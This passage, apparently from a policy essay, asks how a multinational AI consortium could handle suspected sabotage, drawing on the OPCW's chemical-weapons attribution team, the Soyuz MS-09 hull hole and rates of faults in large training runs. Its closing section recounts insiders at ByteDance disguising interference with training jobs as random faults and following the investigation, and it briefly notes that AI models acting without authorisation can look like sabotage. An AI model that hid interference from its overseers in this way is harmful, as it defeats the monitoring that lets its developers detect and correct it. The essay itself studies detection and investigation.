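Like better tests, an independent investigator could have kept Member A in the project. Suppose that an investigator who can question people and read their messages would expose 60% of the saboteurs that every technical test had missed, and would never blame an innocent partner. If the investigator cleared Member B, Member A's suspicion would fall from 7.3% to 3.1%, well below the 6% at which it would leave.

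The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, has had a team of this kind at work since 2019. The OPCW's 193 members include Syria, which the team has repeatedly blamed for chemical attacks, and Syria's ally Russia.

### What happened, and then who did it

During Syria's civil war the OPCW sent a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but the mission had no authority to name a culprit. The United Nations Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015 to do that. The mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks and the jihadist group Islamic State for others. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate in November 2017, after the investigators had held Syria responsible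 for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

This division of labour matches the separate questions in Member A's accusation. A government can accept that somebody released chlorine and still dispute who did it. The fact-finders also have less at stake politically, so they can admit doubt more easily. Al-Bab's *Quick guide to chemical weapons investigations in Syria* lists two incidents in Aleppo in 2016 in which the fact-finders could not confidently say whether anyone had used a chemical as a weapon. Under the present rules, an incident like that never reaches the attribution team.

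### The vote of June 2018

After the veto, nobody had the job of naming culprits. Britain and ten other countries called a special session of the OPCW's members, where Britain proposed giving that job to the organisation's staff. In Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), a British minister explains that the session was to address attacks in Malaysia, Syria, Iraq and Britain. Britain was therefore proposing an independent investigator while accusing Russia of the attack in Britain, the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in March 2018.

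Russia and China offered a rival draft, then withdrew it in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi also withdrew. The members rejected five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes. On 27 June 2018 they adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24, as the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records. Russia, Syria, China and Iran voted against it, but so did India and South Africa. India told the session that it had come to strengthen the treaty, according to the Indian Embassy in the Netherlands' *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (2018).

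The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and it won 77%. Another 26 states abstained, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict. If abstentions had counted as votes cast, support would have been 62% and the proposal would have failed.

The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) requires the staff to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria that the fact-finders have confirmed or think likely, if the earlier mechanism never reported on them. The staff must also pass their evidence to a UN body that prepares criminal cases. The OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do this, and it began work in June 2019. In November 2018, before the team started, members voted down a Russian-backed draft to curb the new powers by 82 to 30. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia and its allies were also challenging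 the organisation's budget, which members normally approve without a vote.

### Five reports

The team has published five reports. The casualty figures for the first come from Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* (2020) and those for the second from the OPCW (2021).

| Published | Attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | The Syrian air force dropped two sarin bombs and, on a hospital, a chlorine cylinder, affecting at least 106 people |
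| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder, affecting 12 named people |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders, killing 43 named people |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State attacked the town with sulfur mustard |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder, injuring 35 named people |

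The team named a culprit every time, but that doesn't mean it could do so for every attack. It chooses its cases partly by how much reliable information already exists, so it may never investigate the hardest ones.

The Marea report shows that the team can blame someone other than the Syrian government, but it is weak evidence of impartiality. Syria, Russia and the Western states were all fighting Islamic State, so none of them had a reason to object when the team blamed it.

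### How the team investigated Kafr Zeita

The team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026) sets out its method for investigating an incident at Kafr Zeita, an opposition-held town north of Hama. On the evening of 1 October 2016, a yellow gas cylinder hit the top of a cave system about 300 metres from an underground hospital, burst and rolled down the slope. The team worked on the case from March 2024 to December 2025. It reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, obtained data on 13 samples and hired nine outside experts, none of whom had worked on the incident before.

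The team started from rival explanations, including the former Syrian government's claim that its enemies had staged chemical attacks. In one version of that claim, someone had released a chemical by other means and left an old cylinder at the scene. In another, nobody had released anything and the victims were acting. The investigators then looked for evidence that would differ depending on which explanation was true.

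| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Somebody planted an empty commercial cylinder | Traces of chlorine were strongest at the broken neck, and the damage fitted a high-speed impact |
| Somebody planted a cylinder from an earlier attack | Its brass valve still had a colour that fades within days |
| Fighters fired it from the ground | It had no rocket motor and was far too big for any known gun |
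| An aeroplane dropped it | The aeroplane would have had to fly very low and slowly, on a path that no witness described |

The chemical evidence is the most persuasive. Chloride, which chlorine leaves behind in rust, was about seven times more concentrated at the cylinder's neck than on its body. A chlorine compound in the paint was 21 times more concentrated there, as expected if gas had escaped from the top. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show that the valve's stump was red-brown. When a forensic laboratory exposed similar brass to chlorine gas, it turned the same colour, while bleach turned it black-green. A forger would have needed skilled chemists and several chemicals to reproduce the whole pattern.

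A ballistics expert calculated from the dents that the cylinder had struck the ground at about 120 metres per second. The valley is only 20 to 30 metres deep, and an object that falls 30 metres reaches about 24 metres per second, so throwing the cylinder off the ridge could not have caused this damage. A second expert simulated more than 40,000 drops. The best fit was a drop from a helicopter at a height of more than 550 metres, and 20 witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter.

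#### From a helicopter to a government

The opposition groups had no aircraft, so a helicopter would have come from the Syrian or the Russian air force, both of which flew the Mi-8/17. Of the 13 airbases within range, the opposition held six. The team set aside one more because it was too far away and too close to the front. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at four of the remaining six, and witnesses, including at least five of the opposition's aircraft spotters, pointed to the base at Hama. The air force had lent several helicopters there to the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian army unit.

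The evidence is weaker at this stage. The team ruled out Russia mainly because it had found nothing that implicated Russia, which is a weaker reason than the chemical evidence against staging. Flight records from Hama show no helicopter leaving at the right time. The team's experts said Syria might well have kept a chemical mission out of its records. That is plausible, but Member A says the same when Member B produces clean logs, and it means the records could hardly have cleared anyone. The team also had recordings said to be of the pilot talking to the control tower, but could not confirm that they were genuine.

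Another argument against forgery is based on the cylinder's design. It sat in a metal cradle with three fins, which the team had not seen in any earlier attack. Similar cradles later turned up at Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma. A forger who wanted to incriminate the government would have copied a weapon it was already using, and could not have guessed which one it would adopt later. This argument relies on the team's findings about the later attacks, so someone who thinks the opposition staged those too can say that it reused its own design.

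The team did not establish who had given the order. It found nothing to suggest that a rogue unit had acted alone, and it believes that the high command had given field commanders the authority to use chlorine. In a consortium, the response could depend on who gave the order, since the members would treat sabotage by Member B's government differently from sabotage by one of its employees.

#### Custody of the evidence

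The OPCW received the cylinder on 12 April 2017, more than six months after the attack, and nobody from the organisation had watched over it before then. To establish whether it was the same cylinder seen at the site, the investigators checked where and when the photographs from the morning after had been taken. A munitions specialist then compared the cylinder in the photographs with the one in storage and concluded that they were the same.

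From then on, staff recorded every transfer, gave each sample a code and a tamper-proof seal, and sent samples to two laboratories together with control samples whose contents they already knew. If a laboratory had found chemicals in a clean control sample, or missed them in a contaminated one, staff would have known it had made an error. The team keeps its files on a network with no outside connection and records access in a log that nobody can edit.

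A consortium could copy most of this cheaply. Gaps in the evidence from before the investigators arrive are the hardest to close later, which is a reason to preserve a suspect checkpoint and its data as soon as a fault appears.

#### What "reasonable grounds" means

The team states its conclusions as "reasonable grounds to believe", a standard it defines as requiring a sufficient and reliable body of information. Most international fact-finding bodies use this standard. It is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require, and the team does not assign it a percentage.

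The team establishes facts but, unlike a court, leaves it to others to judge the accused. The OPCW's members decide whether a state has broken the treaty and what to do about it. This makes a modest standard of proof easier to defend, but in practice the distinction makes little difference to a government named as responsible for a gas attack.

### Did the members have the right to create it?

Russia objects that the treaty gives the OPCW technical tasks and no power to assign blame. It argues that only the Security Council can hold a state responsible for a chemical attack, and that members could not give the OPCW this power by majority vote because doing so required a treaty amendment. The objection has some force. States joined on the terms they had ratified, and members of any organisation may reasonably fear a majority that keeps reading new powers into an old text. Russia also showed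 its contempt for the OPCW by comparing it to a sinking ship (Newstalk, 2018).

The majority answered in the decision itself by citing Article VIII of the treaty, which lets the members decide any matter within the treaty's scope and requires them to review whether states are complying. It also requires the staff to report doubts about compliance that they can't resolve. It is hard to review compliance after an attack without asking who carried it out.

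Russia's reading would also have let the accused block attribution. Russia can veto any Security Council decision, and a single vote against a treaty amendment defeats it, so Syria alone could have blocked one. This doesn't prove that Russia was wrong about the law, and winning a vote doesn't settle whether the majority had the authority to decide the matter. The founders of a consortium can avoid this dispute by writing the power to name culprits into the original agreement.

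### The dissent over Douma

The most damaging dispute began inside the OPCW. In March 2019 the fact-finders reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma the year before. Two former inspectors disagreed. One had concluded in an engineering assessment, leaked that May, that someone had more likely placed the two cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. The other had complained in an internal email of June 2018 that edits to a draft misrepresented the facts. Russia and Syria treated the leaks as proof that managers had suppressed evidence to reach the answer Western governments wanted.

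The OPCW responded with an inquiry into the leaks, listed in the archive of its *Douma* page as an independent investigation into "possible breaches of confidentiality". The inquiry found that both men had broken the rules. The organisation's head, Fernando Arias, said that the men had incomplete information, that much of the analysis took place after their involvement ended, and that he stood by the report.

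These replies only partly addressed the criticism, because someone who broke confidentiality could still be right about a dent in a cylinder. The attribution team gave a better answer in January 2023, when it published its own study of Douma and concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders. People who doubted the fact-finders' competence had good reason to take this second study seriously, but those who thought the whole organisation was corrupt did not, because it had produced both studies.

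The episode suggests that an investigator should publish internal disagreements alongside its conclusions, as many courts do with dissenting opinions. Critics can quote a dissent published in an annex, but if it leaks instead, they can also say that somebody tried to hide it.

### Evidence from one side of the war

Syria's former government refused to let the team into the country. Much of the physical evidence therefore came from areas that the government's enemies held, and had been handled by people with reason to hate the government. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, which has documented 222 chemical attacks in the war, describes itself as a primary source for all the team's reports in a statement welcoming the fifth (SNHR, 2026). A sceptic can fairly ask how useful careful laboratory work is if a party to the conflict chose the samples.

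The team replies that it never relies on a single item and looks for agreement between sources that could not easily have coordinated. For example, a witness who lies about seeing a helicopter can't also control whether chloride is found in the rust. The team repeatedly asked the former government for evidence and received nothing concrete, so that government had helped create the gap in the evidence it complained about. Its refusal doesn't prove guilt, since an innocent state that thought the team illegal might also have refused.

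The team could enter Syria in 2025, but security and logistical problems kept it from reaching Kafr Zeita before it finished its work. It judged that a visit so many years later would probably have added little, because the site had since been damaged further.

### What the findings changed

In July 2020, after the first report, the OPCW's Executive Council called on Syria to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the places where it had made or stored them. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The European Union has imposed sanctions on officials and scientists from the former government. EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, says the EU is ready to consider more sanctions in light of the fifth report.

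So the findings gave states that already believed them an agreed basis for action. Whether they changed anyone's mind is less clear. Opposition fell from 24 votes in June 2018 to 15 in April 2021, which may mean some governments had become uneasy about defending Syria. But the votes were on different questions, more states abstained the second time, and Russia still voted against.

Bayes' rule helps explain why a hostile government can read several such reports and hardly change its mind. Suppose, for illustration, that it puts the chance that Syria used chemical weapons at 10%, and is 90% sure that the team would blame Syria whatever the evidence. A report that blames Syria then has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.9, so it raises the government's estimate from 10% to 11%. Three more such reports leave it at 11%, because the same bias would explain all of them. More laboratory work can't help,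 because the team would have to persuade the government that its investigators are not biased.

Syria made the clearest change of position. President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024. Two months later his successor promised the OPCW unrestricted access, and in September 2025 the new authorities gave the team documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations. But no report had persuaded Assad's government. The people who had fought it were now in power and had their own reasons to want it blamed. The flight records they handed over did not show the flight the team was looking for, which counts in their favour.

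### Can the suspects' own organisation be independent?

The OPCW's members fund the team and decide what it may do, and some of them are suspects or accusers. The organisation has tried to limit their influence by including people from all five of its regional groups in the team and having outside experts work separately from one another. No single member can end the team's mandate, which is the main improvement on the earlier mechanism, which Russia ended with a veto.

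Funding is a weaker point in the case for the team's independence. The OPCW's *Investigation and Identification Team (IIT)* news page lists voluntary contributions to the organisation's work from Britain, New Zealand, Ireland, Denmark and Finland, all of which voted to create the team. The contributions are not evidence that these countries bought a result, but a state that already distrusts the team will notice where the money comes from.

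Blocking a decision at the OPCW takes more than a third of the votes cast, which is hard for a suspect to gather in such a large organization. In a consortium of four with the same rule, Member B would need only one ally. The members would do better to appoint the investigator and pay several years' costs before the project starts, and to let the mandate run unless all of them agree to end it.

Even then, the member that is thinking of leaving has to trust the investigator. In the example, clearing Member B lowered the suspicion to 3.1% because Member A trusted the investigator completely. If Member A thought there was a 50% chance that the investigator would clear Member B regardless of guilt, the suspicion would fall only to 5.2%, and Member A would narrowly decide to stay. If that chance rose above about 68%, Member A would leave.

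An AI consortium could give its investigator the power to demand records and interviews, which the OPCW's team lacks, and set rules on when a member may call for an inspection. The investigator would need that power because tampering with data is harder to attribute than an air attack. At Kafr Zeita, the investigators could rule out everyone without a helicopter. With the 400 examples, there are many more suspects and no physical evidence comparable to a dent or a corroded valve.

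The OPCW's work was also slow. The fact-finders reported on Kafr Zeita more than five years after the attack, and the attribution team reported four years after that. A consortium in the middle of training a model might have only weeks, so its members would have to decide what to do about the model and their partnership before they had an answer.

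## The case for carrying on without a verdict: the hole in Soyuz MS-09

Members of a joint project can also repair the fault, guard against another and keep working without finding out who was responsible. Supporters of this option argue that partners can tolerate a lot of doubt if each would lose heavily by leaving.

Both points raise the leaving threshold, which was 6% for Member A. Suppose A can't finish the model without its partner, so its gain from staying with an honest partner, *B*, is $12 billion instead of $3 billion. The threshold becomes 12/59, or about 20%. If the members can also limit further damage enough to cut A's possible loss, *L*, from $47 billion to $12 billion, the threshold rises to 50%, and A should stay unless sabotage is more likely than not.

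Russia and the United States have kept the International Space Station running since 2018 without agreeing on who drilled a hole in a Russian spacecraft docked to it.

### The leak and the repair

Soyuz MS-09 had brought a Russian, an American and a German to the station in June 2018 and was due to take them home in December. On the evening of 29 August, controllers in Houston and Moscow saw the station's air pressure falling. Zak (2018), in *Unexplained hole aboard Soyuz puzzles crew, stirs up wild theories*, puts the rate at about 0.8 millibars an hour, less than 0.1% of normal pressure. The controllers let the six crew members sleep. The next morning they traced the leak to the wall behind the Soyuz's toilet, and the German astronaut, Alexander Gerst, put his finger over the hole.

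The hole was about 2 mm wide and was in the upper section of the spacecraft, according to NASA's *International Space Station Status* (2018). The crew covered it with tape, and then the Soyuz's commander, Sergey Prokopyev, plugged it with gauze and epoxy. Flight controllers in Moscow topped up the station's air with oxygen from a Russian cargo ship, and the pressure stayed stable.

The station's American commander, Drew Feustel, wanted to wait before making a permanent repair. SpaceNews reports that he asked for a test on the ground first and about 24 more hours. He thought the crew had "one shot at it" and that a failed patch might force a spacecraft to go home early. Moscow told its cosmonauts to go ahead. SpaceNews (2018) described this as perhaps the first major rift between NASA and Roscosmos, Russia's state space corporation, over the station's daily operations. Either side could have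 looked guilty to a suspicious observer, since the Americans wanted to delay the repair and the Russians wanted to cover the hole before anyone had studied it properly.

### Rogozin's remarks and the spacewalk

Controllers first suspected a meteoroid, but photographs showed drill marks. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Roscosmos, said in early September that someone had made several attempts at drilling. SpacePolicyOnline's *Rogozin Wants to Know Who Made the Hole in Soyuz MS-09* (2018) reports that he called it "a matter of honor" for Energia, the company that built the Soyuz, to find the culprit. He refused to rule out "deliberate interference in space".

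Russian media began to speculate about the Americans. Some people in the Russian space industry told Zak they wondered whether the hole was connected to a dispute with NASA over certifying new American spacecraft that would end the Soyuz's monopoly on carrying crews.

Feustel told the American network ABC that the crew "had nothing to do with this", according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Prokopyev filmed a tour of the patched compartment and said everyone aboard was living in peace and friendship. On 12 September Russia's deputy prime minister for the space industry, Yuri Borisov, said it was unacceptable to cast suspicion on any of the crew before the investigation finished.

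Rogozin and his American counterpart, Jim Bridenstine, spoke for the first time that same day, about two weeks after the leak. In a joint statement published by NASA, they agreed to continue normal operations and to offer no explanations until the investigation was over. Roscosmos would lead the investigation and NASA would support it.

Roscosmos first promised results by mid-September. The Russian state news agency TASS then gave the date as the end of November, and its *Roscosmos never accused NASA astronauts of drilling hole in Soyuz* reported that Rogozin had moved it to some time after 20 December. Meanwhile, Russian media had quoted him as saying that the hole was not a manufacturing defect. NASA's *Statement on International Space Station Leak Investigation* (2018) replied that this did not necessarily mean someone had made the hole on purpose.

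On 11 December Prokopyev and Oleg Kononenko went outside to look at the hole from the other side. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russian Spacewalkers Find The Other Side of the Hole* (2018) describes how they cut through insulation and debris shielding with makeshift tools during a spacewalk of 7 hours and 45 minutes. NASA says they collected samples of sealant that had come through the hole, but Spaceflight Now reports that one of them said he saw no traces "that can help us determine anything".

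Nine days later the Soyuz took its crew home safely, as planned. Only one of its three sections survives re-entry, and the hole was in another, so the best physical evidence, the hull around the hole, burned up in the atmosphere. Investigators were left with photographs, samples and whatever they had already learned.

In September 2019 Rogozin told a science conference, "What happened is clear to us, but we won't tell you anything." Bridenstine said the Russians hadn't told him anything either. *Russia Says It Will Keep Source of Hole (and Air Leak)* (Howell, 2019) reports that Bridenstine called holes in the station unacceptable but did not want "one item" to set back the relationship.

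### The anonymous claims of 2021

The dispute returned in August 2021, when TASS quoted an unnamed senior source in the Russian space industry as saying that somebody unfamiliar with the Soyuz had drilled the hole in weightlessness. According to Gizmodo, a longer TASS article accused a particular NASA astronaut. TASS was replying to American criticism of Russia's space programme, after a newly arrived Russian module had fired its thrusters by mistake and turned the whole station over. Nobody has published any evidence that the astronaut drilled the hole.

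Kathy Lueders, NASA's head of human spaceflight, said that the accusation was not credible and that the agency stood behind the astronaut. NASA Administrator Bill Nelson agreed. *Russian space officials try to blame NASA astronaut for Soyuz air leak* (Thompson, 2021) reports that video from the station showed no American near the Russian segment before the leak or when it began.

The TASS article suggested that someone could have tampered with the video, a claim Member A could make about Member B's logs. It also complained that the American astronauts had not taken lie-detector tests, but these are too unreliable for a refusal to mean much. Its other complaint was that Russia had not been able to check the station's drills for metal from the hull. Checking the drills was a better idea, and if the two agencies had done it together in the first week, they might have cleared the crew or found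 a real lead.

On 26 November 2021 Roscosmos said it had handed all its results to law enforcement, according to TASS's *Investigation results into hole in Russia’s Soyuz MS-09 handed over*. Roscosmos did not publish them. Gizmodo (2021) found no official word of a criminal case. In January 2024 the fact-checking site Snopes reported that the cause was still not publicly known, though many experts thought a manufacturing defect likely.

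### A hole drilled in the factory or in orbit

Much of what the public knows about the hole comes from unnamed Russian sources who contradict one another. Most of the main evidence reported by Zak, RFE/RL and TASS can fit either explanation.

| Evidence | If someone drilled the hole on the ground | If someone drilled it in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Marks of up to eight attempts | A careless worker's drill slipped | The drill slipped because a floating person had nothing to brace against |
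| No leak for nearly three months | Glue in the hole dried out and the air pressure pushed it out | There was no hole until August |
| Glue | The crew reportedly saw traces in the hole | The available photographs show none |
| Access | The spot was easy to reach before workers fitted out the compartment | Astronauts had a drill, and could have entered while two cosmonauts were on a spacewalk |

The best argument that the hole was made in orbit is that a spacecraft with a hole would have failed its vacuum-chamber test before launch. But in 2018 another source told TASS that the Soyuz had passed its pressure-chamber tests before it went to the final assembly hangar, where the damage might have happened. Alexander Zheleznyakov of the Russian Academy of Cosmonautics also told TASS that a hole patched with glue is hard to detect.

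The best argument that the hole was drilled at the factory is its position. Early simulations at Energia reportedly showed that anyone working in the finished compartment would have needed a drill about half a metre long. Nobody has shown that the astronauts' drill was that long. A crew member who drilled the hole would also have damaged a ship that three of the crew needed to get home.

Meduza's *Crew members probably didn't sabotage the International Space Station* (2018) relays a report that Energia's own commission had traced the hole to before the launch. A later Energia inquiry found that some employees were poorly skilled, and at least one of them resigned, according to Interfax reports cited by SpaceNews. A company rarely blames its own factory without reason, so these reports deserve more weight than a claim by an official who would rather blame someone else. However, the reports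 were anonymous, and Roscosmos later rejected their conclusion.

On this evidence, a worker probably drilled the hole by mistake and hid it with glue. In that case the cover-up was deliberate, but there was no sabotage.

### What kept the station running

The partners could contain the damage without knowing who had made the hole. The crew needed only a pressure gauge to see that the patch was holding. Energia also decided to inspect more than ten other spacecraft in production, along with those waiting at the launch site. The inspections were worth doing under either explanation because they would find any similar hole before a crew flew.

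They also needed one another. NASA had retired the space shuttle in 2011, which left the Soyuz as the only way to get a crew to the station. According to a US government report, neither of the planned American replacements was expected to be certified before late 2019. So on 11 October 2018, six weeks after the leak, the American Nick Hague launched on the next Soyuz. Its rocket failed on the way up for a reason unrelated to the hole. Hague and his Russian commander landed safely, and NASA kept using the Soyuz.

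Russia also depended on the United States, whose solar panels supplied part of the power used in the Russian segment. Russian engines provided much of the thrust that kept the station in orbit. Neither country could easily have run the station alone.

#### Rules that did not require a culprit

The partners had signed their agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. The text, printed in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), leaves each partner in control of its own hardware and its own citizens aboard. NASA has overall responsibility for managing the station, but this rule helps explain why Moscow could order the repair of a Russian ship despite an American commander's doubts.

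Under Article 16, the states give up their claims against one another, and against one another's contractors and employees, for damage that arises from work on the station. If the hole was an accident, the governments could settle who should pay without proving who caused it. Russia could still have made a claim against Energia, because the waiver does not cover a state's claims against its own contractors.

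The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct either. Without that exception, a partner could deliberately wreck another's hardware and owe nothing. But the exception also makes a finding of sabotage worth money to the victim, and the article does not specify who has to prove intent or how.

Article 22 lets each state prosecute its own citizens for crimes. If an American had endangered a cosmonaut, Russia could have demanded consultations about who should prosecute. Russia could then have brought its own case only if the United States agreed, or if the United States failed to assure Russia within 90 days that it would submit the case to American authorities. This protects an astronaut from a hostile foreign court, though Russia might not have trusted an American decision to drop the case. Russia does not appear to have used the procedure, at least publicly.

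For other disputes, any partner can demand talks between governments, and the partner it asks must agree promptly. If the talks fail, the partners may go to mediation or arbitration, but they don't have to. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a partner, so the others never had to vote on whether Russia or the United States was guilty.

### Would they have stayed if they could have left?

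The obvious objection is that the station survived because nobody could leave in practice. Any state could legally have withdrawn with a year's notice, but if NASA had broken with Russia in 2018, it would have had no way to send anyone to its own laboratory. Bridenstine may have been patient only because he had a single supplier. The agreement's drafters seem to have thought about this kind of dependence in Canada's case. Because they considered Canada's contribution essential, they required it to leave its hardware in working order for the United States if it withdraws. They put no such duty on Russia or the United States.

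Later events are a better test, because by 2021 NASA could also reach the station on the Dragon, a capsule built by the American company SpaceX. The accusation made that year was more personal than anything Rogozin had said in 2018, and NASA could have cut back the partnership because it depended less on the Soyuz. Instead, Nelson was hoping to put a cosmonaut on a Dragon.

The partners were still working together in June 2026, when they faced new leaks in the Russian segment. SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* explains that NASA already kept the hatch between the Russian and US segments closed whenever anyone opened a certain Russian tunnel. On 5 June Roscosmos planned to cut away a bracket to reach the suspected leak. Scientific American reports that NASA thought this was risky and sent five people to shelter in their Dragon. Roscosmos put off the repair,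 and the five went back to work. Eight years earlier, Feustel could only ask Moscow for more time. A partner that can protect itself has less to lose by staying, so some independence may help hold a project together.

This answers only part of the objection. NASA no longer needed the Soyuz for every crew, but the two halves of the station still depended on each other. The case therefore can't show that partners would carry on if neither needed the other at all.

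An AI consortium could come much closer to that situation, since a member that leaves with a copy of the model already has what the project was meant to produce. Supporters of carrying on can reply that the copy soon becomes outdated, and that the member still needs the others' chips, data and engineers to build the next model. Members depend on each other more during training, because an unfinished checkpoint is of little use to a state without the computing power to finish it. That dependence is weakest on the day training ends, so an unresolved accusation is more likely to break up the consortium then than six months earlier.

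The members could strengthen the tie by dividing up what they all need, with one hosting the chips, for instance, and another supplying the power. But each could then also threaten to cut the others off. And if Member A needs Member B much more than B needs A, only A's threshold for leaving rises substantially, so B could do a lot of harm before A responded.

Containment would also be harder. A pressure gauge responds to any serious leak, even one nobody has thought to look for. The engineers who deleted the 400 examples could confirm that they had closed one gap in the model, but they had no single instrument that could detect others. If the examples were sabotage, whoever planted them may have planted more. So Member A could not cut *L* as far as the station's crew could with tape and epoxy.

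Carrying on can also be unfair to whoever is under suspicion. The NASA astronaut had no way to clear her name, because Roscosmos kept its findings secret and no procedure required it to publish them or withdraw the claim. Lueders and Nelson defended her, but NASA's official statement in 2021 described the repair and the safe return of the Soyuz without rejecting the accusation. Cowing (2021) argued in *More Drill Hole ?????* that Rogozin could simply have said the stories were untrue. Partners that agree to leave a question open could also agree not to name a suspect, in public or through the press, without sharing their evidence with each other.

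## How often an anomaly in an AI system is sabotage

People who would exclude or investigate a partner expect sabotage to be common enough to plan for, while those who would carry on expect nearly every fault to be an accident. A small difference in how common they expect sabotage to be can decide whether a project survives. Member A began with a 5% suspicion of its partner and, by Bayes' rule, ended at 7.3%, above the 6% threshold at which it would leave. Had it begun at 4%, it would have ended at 5.9% and stayed.

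Nobody has measured how often an anomaly in an AI system built by a consortium of rival states is sabotage, but AI companies have documented many anomalies. The cause may be a fault in the training or engineering, an insider who interfered on purpose, or a model doing something that nobody authorised. Misconduct by a model is not sabotage in the sense used here, because no member or employee intended the harm, but it can look the same from the outside.

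### Faults in large training runs

Training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks, and chips fail often in that time. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of those interruptions, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports the same share for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips.

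Most of these failures would worry no one, because a part breaks and the job stops. Silent data corruption is harder to recognise, because a chip gives a wrong result without raising an error and the training continues. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed silent data corruption for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and that Google estimated it happened every week or two during Gemini's training. In the 32,000-chip job, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers often had to investigate these by hand, and found some only when they tested the model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists ageing parts and manufacturing defects among the causes. Some of these faults are intermittent, so a defective chip may work correctly while an engineer checks it.

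ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has published its own failure counts. Over three months, its monitoring system detected 38,236 failures with an explicit error and 5,948 without one, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

None of this shows that sabotage is rare. *L4* (2025) sorted 428 failed training jobs into hardware, user, platform and framework faults. It had no category for sabotage, so it would probably have counted a deliberately misconfigured job as a user fault.

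The figures are also mostly for interruptions, but Member A complained of a selective gap in what the model can do. A failing chip is unlikely to cause a gap specific to a national power grid. Mislabelled data is a much more plausible accidental cause, but none of these sources gives a rate for it.

### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models (Fortune, 2024). According to an internal notice that November, the intern, Tian Keyu, had altered code in June and July to attack his team's training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. The company sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance called online rumours of millions of dollars in losses and more than 8,000 affected chips "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker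 Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

Tian said on a podcast in October 2026 that he had used a script to stall or stop one other intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days, because that intern kept shutting down colleagues' work and managers had done nothing about it. Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a very different version, and five of them vouched for it by name. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares the two accounts.

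The former colleagues say that the interference lasted from March to July 2024, affected two projects and was made to look like random faults. At the worst point, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause. The former colleagues say Tian attended the meetings and adjusted his methods to what he heard. On 30 July someone found altered code on one machine, and its login records showed only the machine's owner and Tian. When his manager asked why he had logged in, Tian said he wanted to study the code.

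A Beijing court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to Bloomberg, which saw the ruling and is cited in 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the court rejected ByteDance's other claims, including its demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and no judgment on the appeal had appeared by mid-October 2026.

Tian admits that he deliberately stopped a colleague's jobs, but the five-month campaign is still an allegation. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. The witnesses are therefore probably who they claim to be, though they could still be wrong about what Tian did. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) warned that the new material came from one side of the dispute and that Tian had not yet answered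 it.

Even Tian's version of events shows how easily sabotage can be mistaken for random faults. At the rate Meta recorded, a large training run has about 78 interruptions in ten days, so five more would be hard to notice. If his former colleagues are right, a skilled team spent months looking for random faults while the person responsible listened to its theories. A consortium that discussed every anomaly in front of all its members' engineers would also risk letting a saboteur follow the investigation.

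In another case, a Beijing court convicted an engineer surnamed Wang, who had deleted 89 terabytes of another department's data in September 2024 and halted its model training. Evidence from the server showed that Wang had deleted the files, but 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that he claimed to have thought nobody needed them. Prosecutors needed his private messages to establish his motive. He had promised an acquaintance the use of his company's computing power, and they concluded that he was clearing storage space for the acquaintance's model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

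Neither man is accused of working for a government. Their cases show that insiders sometimes damage AI projects for private reasons, but are little evidence of how often a government would order sabotage.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

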